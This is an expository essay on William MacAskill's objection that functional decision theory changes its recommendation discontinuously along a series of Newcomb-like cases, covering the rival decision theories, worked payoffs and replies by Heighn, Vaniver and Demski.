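# The discontinuity objection to functional decision theory

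## Newcomb's problem and the three decision theories

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. It tells an agent to choose the output of her decision algorithm that would be best if the algorithm gave that output everywhere it runs, in her own head or elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as an alternative to the two standard theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Two years later, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that under FDT, an arbitrarily small change to the world can change which act is rational. Whether this is so depends on what an agent can count as tied to her choice under FDT, a question usually introduced with Newcomb's problem.

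### The problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before you arrived, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing you do now can change the contents. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of her past predictions were correct.

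Much of this story is inessential to the problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the prediction could come before, during or after the choice, and that nobody has to believe anything about what you will do. There must be some process whose outcome could support a prediction, and whether you get the million must depend on that outcome, which you must have no causal influence over. Lewis's model case was a simulation in which someone builds a replica of you, puts it in a replica of your predicament, and sees what it takes.

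The argument for two-boxing, which decision theorists call a dominance argument, is that the million is either already there or not, and either way you leave with $1,000 more if you take both boxes. The argument for one-boxing is that people who take one box nearly always leave with the million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. According to Scientific American (1974), many readers who wrote in about the puzzle objected that the dominance argument wrongly assumes the state of the box is probabilistically independent of the act. A committed two-boxer grants the correlation but says that only causal independence matters.

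### The three rules

EDT, CDT and FDT all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. For each act she goes through the possible states of the world, multiplies the value of the outcome in each state by a probability, and adds up the results. The theories disagree about which probability to use. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state and u(a, s) for the value of doing *a* in *s*. Then:

EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

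CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)

FDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Algorithm = a)) × u(a, s)

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each state is, given that she performs the act, so anything that correlates with the act counts. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, describes EDT as picking "the most auspicious action".

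CDT replaces the condition with an intervention. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents a situation as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. To evaluate do(Act = a), the agent sets the act to *a* regardless of its causes, recomputes its direct and indirect effects, and leaves everything else unchanged. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so the probability of a full box is the same whichever act she supposes.

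FDT keeps the surgery but applies it one step earlier, to the output of the algorithm that produces the act rather than to the act itself. The agent sets that output and then recomputes whatever depends on it, including her own behaviour and possibly the behaviour of other things. Her graph therefore has to record logical as well as causal dependence. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the algorithm to the act and another runs from the algorithm to the prediction.

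### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares justify FDT's second arrow with a relation they call subjunctive dependence, which holds between two processes when both depend on the output of the same function. Their example is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one displays 7,336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, though no signal passes between them. Their agreement doesn't require a common cause. Most calculators on Earth share some history, which might explain why they agree, but human and alien calculators would agree just as well if the two species had discovered arithmetic independently.

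Suppose that a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so this mere correlation is irrelevant in FDT. Causal dependence does matter in FDT, because it is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down what the Paris calculator displays, what the scribe writes depends on the calculator's output both causally and subjunctively.

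Newcomb's predictor is like the second calculator. She has a model of you, in her head, on paper or in a computer, and bases her prediction on what the model does. If the model is perfect and you are deterministic, her prediction must match what you do. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model weakens this interdependence but doesn't remove it, just as one calculator's display is still relevant to the other's even though a stray cosmic ray might make one of them err.

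In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe the same relation as one in which several implementations of a function give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons. They do not require the predictor to run a copy of you. In one of their cases, Death finds people by consulting an appointment book that reliably lists where each person will be. Death does not need to know anything about how you think, but in their view the entry still depends on your algorithm, since it says "Damascus" only because your algorithm decides to stay there.

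A predictor's accuracy alone does not make an FDT agent one-box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also describes a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction would be the same whatever her algorithm's output. An EDT agent who knew all of this would do the same, since her act would give her no evidence about the prediction beyond what her eye colour already provides. The two theories recommend different acts only when the act still provides evidence about the prediction. Levinstein and Soares concede in a note that FDT needs a more general theory of when a prediction depends on an agent's algorithm.

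### Why the theory needs logical counterfactuals

Supposing that a fixed algorithm gives a different output is harder to make sense of than supposing a different act, because a function's output on a given input is logically necessary. If your algorithm in fact outputs "one-box" on these inputs, then there is no possible world in which it outputs "two-box" on them, just as there is none in which 6,288 and 1,048 add up to 3,159. Yet FDT compares the options by supposing each output in turn, and at most one of those suppositions can be true. It therefore has to make sense of claims about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. These claims are called logical counterfactuals, or counterpossibles in philosophy.

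Suppose an FDT agent knows that she will one-box and is therefore 99% sure that the opaque box is full. She would still decline to take both boxes. When she imagines two-boxing, she imagines her algorithm outputting "two-box", in which case the predictor, who reasoned about the same algorithm, probably left the box empty. She refuses to imagine a different act while holding fixed the output of the function that produces it, but she does not believe that her choice causes anything in the past.

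Yudkowsky and Soares tried to avoid the impossible supposition by asking "What if I used a different decision function?", but found that this did not help. The predictor is predicting the function you actually use, so to keep her prediction in step with your act, you must imagine her predicting as if that function behaved like another one, which brings back the impossible supposition. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, is more hopeful about a related move. If "your algorithm" means whichever algorithm you turn out to use, then its output is contingent, since you might have used another. Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, argues that this reading suits most human agents, who do not know their own algorithm, and still gives FDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem. An agent who is certain which function she runs must still reason with a counterpossible.

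Philosophers have several theories of counterpossibles, but Yudkowsky and Soares find none of them satisfactory, and they call the lack of a satisfactory theory FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They take the graph of subjunctive dependence as given rather than deriving it from anything more basic. They describe working out its structure from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, though they think it is clear enough what the graph should be in the standard cases.

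### What one-boxing is worth

The three rules give different advice in Newcomb's problem because they put different numbers into the same sum. Take dollars as the measure of value. Let *x* be the probability that a theory gives to a full opaque box supposing you one-box, and *y* the probability it gives supposing you two-box. Then:

Value of one-boxing = 1,000,000 × x

Value of two-boxing = 1,000,000 × y + 1,000

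Subtract the second from the first and write ΔP for x − y:

**Advantage of one-boxing = 1,000,000 × ΔP − 1,000**

So a theory recommends one-boxing when its ΔP exceeds 0.001 and two-boxing when its ΔP falls below that. At exactly 0.001 the two acts are equally good.

Suppose the predictor has accuracy *p*, meaning that, given either act and everything else you know, the probability that she foresaw it correctly is *p*. Under EDT, a full box has probability *p* if you one-box and 1 − *p* if you two-box, so ΔP is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Under CDT, the two probabilities are equal, so ΔP is 0. Under FDT, ΔP is 2*p* − 1 if the prediction depends on your algorithm and 0 if it does not.

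| Theory | ΔP | Advantage of one-boxing at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 2p − 1 | +$979,000 |
| CDT | 0 | −$1,000 |
| FDT, prediction depends on your algorithm | 2p − 1 | +$979,000 |
| FDT, prediction merely correlates with your act | 0 | −$1,000 |

The larger figure is the gap between $990,000, the expected value of one-boxing at 99% accuracy, and $11,000, the expected value of two-boxing. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first of these when they discuss EDT. That must be a slip, since the same probability gives $990,000 in their calculation for FDT.)

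EDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If she is equally accurate for both acts, 2p − 1 exceeds 0.001 as soon as p exceeds 0.5005. Lewis had already reached this threshold in a slightly more general way. He averaged the predictor's estimated reliability over the two acts, which allows her to be better at predicting one than the other, and showed that EDT and CDT disagree whenever the average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Here r is 0.001, so the threshold is again 0.5005.

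### Siding with each rival in turn

FDT gives the same advice as CDT in the smoking lesion problem, an old test case against EDT. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

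This is Newcomb's problem with refraining in place of one-boxing and escaping cancer in place of the full box. EDT therefore recommends refraining, with an advantage of $979,000 on the numbers that Yudkowsky and Soares carry over. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking cannot give her the lesion. FDT also recommends smoking, because the lesion does not model her or compute her decision, so the cancer does not depend on her algorithm and ΔP is 0. In Yudkowsky and Soares's full model, the advantage of smoking is still positive but is less than $1,000, because the agent is unsure whether she is the version of herself who enjoys it.

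Yudkowsky and Soares use CDT's own standards to argue that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem. A causal decision theorist would commit herself to one-boxing if she could do so before the predictor makes a prediction, because the commitment would cause the box to be full. She would turn down a chance to commit herself to not smoking, since that would do nothing for her survival.

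Yudkowsky and Soares call the lesion case badly confused, since a population of EDT agents would not smoke and the correlation would then vanish. They discuss it only because of its historical importance. Levinstein and Soares prefer XOR Blackmail. In this case, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and you will pay, or it has termites and you will not. Once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that the house is sound, so EDT pays. FDT and CDT both refuse, because your algorithm affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

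In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, FDT gives the same recommendation as EDT. You and the copy sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. You each get 3 if you both cooperate and 1 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Hofstadter (1983) used these payoffs in his canonical version of the game in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, following the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

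CDT defects because your choice has no effect on the copy's, and defecting pays more whatever the copy does: 5 instead of 3 if it cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. EDT cooperates because cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too, and mutual cooperation pays 3 while mutual defection pays 1. FDT compares the same two payoffs and also cooperates, but it does so because you and the copy run one algorithm on the same inputs and so must make the same choice. Levinstein and Soares extend this reasoning to a twin who runs only a close approximation of your algorithm, which is why they think FDT needs an account of similarity between algorithms as well as one of logical counterfactuals.

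Lewis argued that a dilemma of this kind is a Newcomb problem, with the other prisoner's choice in the role of the prediction. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other declines the $1,000. Lewis would have taken the $1,000 himself, no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike.

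## How the objection is built

FDT treats the smoking lesion and Newcomb's predictor differently because the lesion merely correlates with what people do, while the prediction depends on their algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that there is no sharp line between the two. Someone could turn a lesion into a predictor by small steps, and FDT's advice would have to flip at one of them. MacAskill apologised that the critique, posted on LessWrong, was sloppier than a philosophy paper. It gives this argument only four paragraphs, so the strongest version needs some added detail.

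### An agent who reads S

MacAskill begins with a physical process, S, which resembles the lesion. S tends to make people one-box and also influences whether there is money in the opaque box. For example, S could be a gene that leaves a trace in the blood, and the trace could trip a switch that drops the million into the box, without anyone making a prediction. People with the gene usually take one box and find the million, while people without it usually take both and find only the $1,000. FDT recommends two-boxing here, just as it recommends smoking in the lesion case, because whether you have the gene does not depend on your algorithm's output.

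In the next version, an agent replaces the switch. She tests your blood, sees that S will make you a one-boxer, and puts the million in the box herself. The same people get the million as before, but someone is now making predictions, so MacAskill presumes that an FDT adherent would want to recommend one-boxing. This seems arbitrary to him, because S influences the box in both cases and he sees no reason why it should matter so much that the influence passes through another agent.

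MacAskill also suggests intermediate cases, in which an agent does not understand the implications of what she is doing, or understands them only in part. Four clerks could illustrate the range. The first puts the million in the box whenever a test strip turns blue, and has never heard of Newcomb's problem. The second knows that blue strips have something to do with a choice between boxes. The third has read the research on the gene and can explain why its carriers one-box. The fourth works out what you will decide from what the gene does to your reasoning. All four fill the same boxes, yet MacAskill thinks that at some degree of sophistication the clerk must stop being a conduit for a causal process and start instantiating the right sort of algorithm, and that FDT will suddenly switch to one-boxing at that point.

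The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, uses a similar device against a possible repair of FDT. Under the repair, an agent asks what she should expect other algorithms to do, given the output of her own, and ignores everything that is not an algorithm. A lesion is not an algorithm, so she smokes. But suppose the lesion itself is harmless, and an algorithm checks whether she has it and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Not smoking is now evidence that the algorithm did not damage her health, so under the repaired theory she should not smoke, although her prospects are the same as before. Yudkowsky and Soares do not hold the repaired theory, so this is not a counterexample to FDT itself. But it shows that if a theory treats algorithms differently from everything else, a trivial checking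 program can reverse its recommendation.

### S becomes a predictor

In MacAskill's other series, which has no go-between, S itself becomes more complicated and more "agent-y" from one case to the next, until it closely resembles a predictor making predictions. He does not describe the cases in between, but the gene could be replaced by a cluster of cells that responds to several features of your brain, then by a larger cluster that tracks how you weigh gains and losses, and eventually by something that runs through the same considerations as you do and fills the box according to its conclusion. FDT recommends two-boxing at the start and one-boxing at the end, so at some point a tiny change in S's physical make-up must reverse the recommendation. MacAskill finds this very implausible.

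When S itself changes, a defender of FDT has less room to dispute what the theory recommends in the first and last cases. In the series with the clerks, she can deny that reading a gene ever amounts to modelling your algorithm. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in every case, with no discontinuity. In this series, the last case contains a full predictor by stipulation, and FDT's recommendation to one-box against such a predictor is much of the reason for holding the theory.

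### The argument in premises

Both series support the same argument:

1. At one end of the series FDT recommends two-boxing, and at the other end it recommends one-boxing.
2. Each case differs from the next only by a tiny change in the process that fills the box.
3. No change that tiny can alter which act is rational.
4. Therefore FDT gives the wrong recommendation somewhere in the series.

If exactly one act is rational in each case, and no single step can change which act that is, then the same act is rational throughout and FDT cannot be right at both ends. A critic does not have to find the step where the recommendation changes or say which end FDT gets wrong. A causal decision theorist would two-box in every case and an evidential decision theorist would one-box, so both can accept the argument while disagreeing about where FDT errs. FDT is vulnerable because it agrees with CDT about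 lesions and with EDT about predictors, a combination its defenders consider its main attraction.

The assumption that every case has exactly one rational act is hard to reconcile with another of MacAskill's objections. Later in the critique, he uses the example of two calculators to argue that there is often no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, and therefore no fact about what FDT recommends. If he is right, FDT may have no definite recommendation in the middle of the series, in which case it does not switch suddenly there. The two objections work better as alternatives. Either FDT has a definite recommendation in every case and a tiny change reverses it, or it has no definite recommendation in some cases.

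Most of the dispute is about the premise that a tiny change cannot alter which act is rational. The premise is appealing because one more cell in S, or one more fact in a clerk's head, seems irrelevant to how you should choose between two boxes. Philosophers had argued about small differences in Newcomb's problem before. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, an earlier article in *Erkenntnis*, argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is certain to be right or just very likely to be, and that this view, which many people find attractive, manifests a well-documented cognitive illusion. Infallible and fallible predictors at least differ in accuracy, whereas neighbouring cases in MacAskill's series need not. But a defender of FDT can reply that she never counted only accuracy, and that the make-up of the process matters because it determines whether what is in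 the box depends on her algorithm.

### What jumps

Suppose that throughout the series, the box's contents match people's choices 99% of the time. Under FDT, one-boxing is then $1,000 worse than two-boxing as long as S merely correlates with your choice, and $979,000 better once the box's contents depend on your algorithm. If there is nothing between mere correlation and full dependence, one tiny step raises ΔP from 0 to 0.98 and increases the value of one-boxing relative to two-boxing by $980,000.

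This is a value jump, a sudden change in how much better one act is than the other, with a lot at stake on both sides of the change. According to FDT, an agent just short of the line who one-boxes by mistake gives up $1,000, while an agent just past it who two-boxes by mistake gives up $979,000. The agent may be unable to tell which side she is on, since the cases look almost exactly alike.

The jump equals the prize times 2*p* − 1, so it shrinks if the predictor is less accurate or the prize is smaller. Bentham's Bulldog puts only $2,000 in the opaque box in his version of Newcomb's problem, so the jump is much smaller.

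| Prize in the opaque box | Accuracy | Advantage of one-boxing before the jump | Advantage after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 99% | −$1,000 | +$979,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 60% | −$1,000 | +$199,000 |
| $2,000 | 99% | −$1,000 | +$960 |

### What a fair series holds constant

The objection works only if nothing important changes along the series except how well the clerks understand their job. Accuracy is the most obvious thing to control. A clerk who barely understands her job might misread the test strips, and a cleverer one might notice exceptions that can't be predicted from the gene alone. If later clerks matched boxes to choices more accurately, a change in the recommendation might simply reflect better predictions. A fair series therefore keeps accuracy constant.

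The payoffs must stay the same too, including any that the description leaves out. A person, unlike a switch, can hold a grudge or tell your friends that you were greedy, so the critic has to stipulate that the money is the only consequence of your choice.

The agent's knowledge is harder to control. She must know in each case how the box gets filled. If she were unsure whether some clerk counted as a predictor, she would weigh both possibilities, and her ΔP would rise gradually with her confidence instead of jumping. She must also not know whether she has the gene. Otherwise her choice would give her no further evidence about the prediction, as happens to the blue-eyed agent in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments under MacAskill's critique, mentions a way to change a problem's causal structure without changing the evidence, which is to slightly adjust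 a coin that determines which of two structures is in play. But this changes how likely each structure is, and so what the agent should believe about her situation, whereas in MacAskill's series the structure itself changes and the agent knows that it has.

If the critic can hold all of this constant, EDT's ΔP stays at 0.98 and CDT's stays at 0. Only FDT's ΔP changes, depending on the kind of process that fills the box.

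Bentham's Bulldog objects that, under FDT, it matters which of two perfectly correlated predictive processes a Newcomb-type problem uses. Suppose one predictor simulates you, another reads your genes, and both make the same forecast about everyone. Swapping one for the other would never change how much money is in the box. Yet FDT recommends one-boxing if the simulator filled the box and two-boxing if the gene-reader did.

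This complaint does not rely on a series of small steps, so it would stand even if dependence turned out to fade gradually. It is also much more sweeping, since it amounts to denying that anything but correlation should count. Bentham's Bulldog leans towards CDT, but CDT fails that standard too. It recommends one-boxing if a machine fills the box after seeing your choice, and two-boxing if an equally accurate predictor filled it beforehand. He can reply that causing something is a better reason to treat two processes differently than sharing an algorithm with it, but then his complaint no longer rests on perfect correlation.

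### Whether the correlation survives deliberation

Keeping the accuracy constant may be impossible if the agents in the series deliberate by FDT, because S has to make some people one-box and others two-box. Someone who follows FDT works out her ΔP and picks whichever act has the higher expected payoff. When the gene fills the box directly, that act is two-boxing, whether or not she has the gene. In a population of such agents, everyone takes both boxes. The carriers leave with $1,001,000 and the others with $1,000, and nobody's choice is evidence of what is in the box. If half of them carry the gene, the box's contents match their choices only half the time. A predictor who models their reasoning, by contrast, stays accurate whatever they decide.

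So among perfect FDT agents, accuracy would jump from 50% to 99% at some point in the series. At the gene end of the series, EDT's ΔP would also be 0, and an EDT agent in that population who knew all this would also two-box. The jump would then accompany a large change in the evidence, which a fair series rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares raised the same problem about EDT agents and the smoking lesion. A commenter under MacAskill's critique states it more generally, saying that a decision procedure with a "disposition to smoke" is some theory other than FDT, and that asking what a mathematically specified theory would do if it had the lesion makes no sense once you make the question precise.

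A critic might answer that S influences which decision theory people find convincing, which would produce a correlation in the population. But an agent who knows that she follows FDT already has whatever evidence this gives her about the gene, and her choice of boxes adds no further evidence. If S instead made her hand slip, it would correlate with her slips and not her choices.

The critic has a stronger case if the agent follows FDT imperfectly, or is unsure of her own desires, and cannot tell which way S has pushed her. The commenter grants that people are often unsure of their own minds and that a decision theory for such agents is worth having. MacAskill is also asking what people ought to do, and most people do not calculate like ideal FDT agents. But the objection then depends on an account of how FDT applies to imperfect reasoners, which neither side has supplied. A cleaner objection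 would use a series in which both parties deliberate by FDT and their choices correlate for that reason.

### Copies, near-copies and strangers

A prisoner's dilemma can provide such a series. Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version from Yudkowsky and Soares with the same payoffs as Lewis's. Defecting is worth $1,000 to you, and your twin's cooperation is worth $1,000,000. The advantage of cooperating is therefore 1,000,000 × ΔP − 1,000, the same as for one-boxing.

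The objection starts with an exact copy of you who receives the same inputs. One of the copy's childhood memories is changed, then a few habits of thought, then its upbringing, and so on until you face a stranger who has no more in common with you than anyone else does. FDT recommends cooperating with the exact copy and defecting against a stranger whose choice does not depend on your algorithm. If there is no middle ground, then at some point in the series a change as small as a single memory switches the recommendation from cooperating to defecting.

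This series is unfair as it stands, because a partner who is less like you will also match your choices less often. But the critic only needs to show that FDT treats an exact copy differently from a near-copy whose choices match yours just as reliably, so she can leave out the stranger.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that nobody can say how FDT treats near-copies. He asks whether your brother's algorithm would be different if yours were, whether Claude Opus 4.7's would be if Claude Opus 4.6's were, and whether an almost exact copy of you would have a different algorithm if you did. He understands what it means to be confident that a similar twin will cooperate if he does, but sees no further fact about how the two algorithms are related. MacAskill expects a sudden switch, but Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT makes no recommendation unless the match is perfect. He thinks the same is true in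 Newcomb's problem if the predictor does not run an exact simulation of you.

He adds a puzzle about a partner who is psychologically identical to you until the dilemma begins, and who then defects. You don't know this and can't base your choice on it, so the question is which act you in fact have most reason to do. Since your partner will defect anyway, you seem to have most reason to defect. But if you defect, you and your partner have done the same thing after the same history, which suggests that you run the same algorithm and should cooperate. If you cooperate, you and your partner have chosen differently, so you run different algorithms and should have defected. Whether your partner is a copy or a near-copy therefore seems to depend on what you choose.

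*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* gives a more definite answer about near-copies. The post is mainly about updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, but applies its argument to both. Real agents can only approximate the ideal theory, for instance by sampling possible outcomes or by using rules of thumb when exact planning would take too long, and two agents will probably do this in different ways. Their approximations are then different functions, with separate places in the graph. When you suppose that your function has a different output, the output of your partner's function stays the same, so ΔP is 0 and you defect.

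On this account, even the slightest difference between the two approximations prevents cooperation. The post treats a decision theory as a very large table that pairs every possible situation with a recommendation. Two tables that differ in one entry are different tables, even if that entry is only about which sandwich to choose. Two agents might happen to use the same approximation, but according to the post, this is too unlikely to preserve cooperation because there are so many possible approximations.

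The two agents' choices can still be highly correlated. Suppose that each does what the ideal theory recommends 99.5% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that you initially think the theory is equally likely to recommend either act. The near-copy is then about 99% likely to do what you do. You have practically the same evidence about it as about an exact copy whose button registers the wrong choice 1% of the time. Yet under FDT with logical counterfactuals, cooperating is worth $979,000 more than defecting when your partner is the exact copy, and $1,000 less when it is the near-copy.

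This correlation exists because both agents are trying to follow the same theory, so it at least partly avoids the difficulty with the gene. If you already knew for certain what the ideal theory recommends, your own choice would tell you nothing more about your partner's, and the correlation would disappear here too. The example therefore requires agents who are still working out what their theory recommends, as real agents often are.

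Levinstein and Soares would draw the graph differently. They count a twin who runs a close approximation of your algorithm as dependent on it, so an exact copy and a close approximation would be treated alike. That moves the jump further along the series, and removes it only if dependence weakens gradually as similarity decreases. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* also allows for exceptions. If your partner built her approximation by copying yours and adding some noise, hers depends on yours and the two of you may be able to cooperate. A Newcomb predictor who models your particular way of approximating the theory could also depend on you, but one who is just a very good psychologist might not.

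As a remedy, the post proposes replacing logical counterfactuals with conditional probabilities. An agent would then ask how likely her partner is to cooperate, given that her own algorithm outputs "cooperate", and a near-copy would count for almost as much as an exact one. But this brings FDT much closer to EDT. The post acknowledges Troll Bridge, a logical version of the smoking lesion. The counterfactual version of FDT is usually thought to get this case right and the conditional version to get it wrong, though the post's author is unsure what to conclude.

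## The reply that dependence, not agency, decides the case

MacAskill presumed that once a clerk reads the gene and fills the box, an FDT adherent would want to one-box, because someone is now making predictions. In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), Heighn agrees that FDT recommends two-boxing when the gene fills the box directly, but argues that it still does when a clerk reads the gene first. FDT's recommendation turns on whether the prediction and your choice depend on the same function, and Heighn holds that they do not when the prediction is based on looking at S. How closely S or the clerk resembles an agent is irrelevant. Heighn concludes that there is no sharp jump and that MacAskill misunderstood the theory.

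Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, made much the same point in a 2019 comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. According to Vaniver, an FDT agent would one-box in the clerk's case only if she thought S was logically downstream of her decision. S was upstream in the simplest graph Vaniver could construct, and Vaniver asked whether MacAskill had a different graph in mind.

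### The two graphs

In Vaniver's graph, two paths lead down from the gene. One goes to the output of your algorithm and then to your act. The other goes through the test strip and the clerk to the opaque box. Your act and the contents of the box correlate because both paths start at the gene.

To evaluate one-boxing, an FDT agent sets her algorithm's output to "one-box", cuts the arrow into it from the gene, and recomputes everything downstream. Her act is downstream, but the gene, the clerk and the box are not. Suppose half of all people carry the gene and she doesn't know whether she does. Whether she supposes that she one-boxes or two-boxes, the probability that the box is full is one half, so one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. She would get the same figures if a switch replaced the clerk, because the clerk is only a link in a path that her algorithm does not affect.

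In the graph for a predictor who simulates you, a second arrow runs from your algorithm to the simulation, and further arrows lead from there to the prediction and the box. Setting the algorithm's output now changes what is in the box as well as your act, so at 99% accuracy one-boxing has its usual advantage of $979,000. A gene may still influence your algorithm, but it makes no difference to the calculation, because you cut the arrow from it before recomputing anything.

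This reply works well against MacAskill's opening step, where he adds an agent and expects the recommendation to change, but less well against the rest of his argument. MacAskill also wrote that FDT's recommendation would change when the clerk starts instantiating the right sort of algorithm, which is close to what Heighn means by dependence. So he had not simply confused dependence with agency.

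The graph is also less obvious for a clerk who works out what you will decide from how the gene affects your reasoning. She looks at S, like the other clerks, but then follows your reasoning to its conclusion. If your algorithm had reached a different conclusion, she would presumably have reached it too. Heighn's stated reason for two-boxing, that the prediction depends on looking at S, therefore doesn't settle her case. A predictor who scans your brain also looks at a physical state that exists before you decide, and an FDT agent would one-box if the predictor used the scan to simulate the agent. A forecast can therefore depend on your algorithm even when the evidence for it precedes your decision. FDT's recommendation depends on how the predictor gets from that evidence to the forecast.

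Vaniver's comment allows for this. Vaniver describes simulation as just a realistic way to get a dependence between your decision and the prediction, and says that FDT can handle other ways. According to Vaniver, the only difficulty is turning an English description of the problem into the graph. But MacAskill exploits that difficulty with his series of clerks, since the descriptions of two neighbouring clerks may differ by a single fact in one clerk's head.

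### The predictor who goes by nationality

MacAskill's related objection is that a predictor need not run anything like your algorithm. The predictor might go by your nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or by how you have acted in the past. She might also have painted the transparent box green because green is your favourite colour and you will struggle not to pick it up. MacAskill thinks the vast majority of ways to predict someone are like this. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, even though the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

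Heighn and Vaniver accept that an FDT agent should two-box against the nationality predictor. Vaniver says you should one-box if the predictor uses features that you can control by deciding to one-box, because that makes a full box more likely. But if the predictor goes by whether you are Scottish, you can't affect the prediction, so you may as well take the extra $1,000.

MacAskill answers that FDT then loses much of its initial motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation or using some other method. Heighn replies that the original motivation doesn't matter, only whether FDT gets the problem right. But this doesn't answer MacAskill's question, which is why anyone should think two-boxing is right here if one-boxing is right against a simulator.

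A better answer is based on the payoffs. Suppose half the people who face the problem are Scottish and half are English, and that 99% of Scots one-box and 99% of the English two-box. The predictor puts the million in the box for every Scot and nobody else.

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish chooser | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English chooser | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average over both nationalities | $990,000 | $11,000 |

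The averages are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. But within each nationality, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. One-boxers do better on average only because nearly all of them are Scottish.

A commenter under MacAskill's critique makes this point about an English chooser. He can two-box, as is typical of his group, and leave with $1,000, or one-box and leave with nothing, but he can't get the million. The commenter adds that EDT might recommend two-boxing as well, since one-boxing is no evidence of a full box for someone who knows he is English. The English chooser is in the same position as the blue-eyed agent in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Even the evidential case for one-boxing disappears for choosers who know their nationality and know that the predictor uses nothing else, so MacAskill would need a chooser who doesn't know which group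 she is in.

Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from advance commitment gives them a reason to treat the two predictors differently. Committing to one-box would lead a simulator to fill the box, but it would not change your nationality, so it would not affect a prediction based on nationality. Two-boxing against the nationality predictor is therefore consistent with at least one of the arguments that motivated FDT. It conflicts with the simpler argument that you should one-box because one-boxers tend to be rich, but the same reasoning implies that you should not smoke in the lesion case, where FDT's defenders already reject it.

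Another commenter proposes asking how easily you could make the predictor wrong. A Scot who takes both boxes makes the nationality predictor wrong, because it predicted she would take one, whereas a simulator would have predicted that she would take both. The test explains the distinction clearly, but it can't persuade a causal decision theorist, who would say that the simulation has already finished and that a different choice now would make its forecast wrong too. The test distinguishes the two predictors only if you already accept FDT's way of supposing a different choice.

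MacAskill's complaint about how often FDT recommends one-boxing is stronger. Abram Demski, who suggested to him that an FDT agent could simply two-box in these cases, sympathizes with this complaint and shares the intuition that FDT two-boxes more than its defenders would like. Demski separates evidential Newcomb problems, in which your act is evidence about the prediction, from functional ones, in which the prediction depends on your algorithm. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see whether the million is there before you choose. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a functional problem although it is not an evidential one, so Demski finds it reasonable that some problems are evidential but not functional. Where FDT two-boxes too often, Demski would rather add a requirement to the theory of logical counterfactuals than give up the project.

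Demski also doubts that nationality is as independent of your algorithm as it looks. You can't choose your nationality, but what the predictor can infer from it might depend slightly on an algorithm you share with others of that nationality. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a particular fairy tale as children, that you are one of them, and that this is connected with why you two-box. If your algorithm had output "one-box", those other readers might have one-boxed too, which would have changed the predictor's statistics about Scots. The effect on her prediction depends on how she uses those statistics. If she fills the box for any nationality in which most people one-box, raising the share of Scots who one-box from 45% to 55% would change her prediction, but raising it from 75% to 85% would not.

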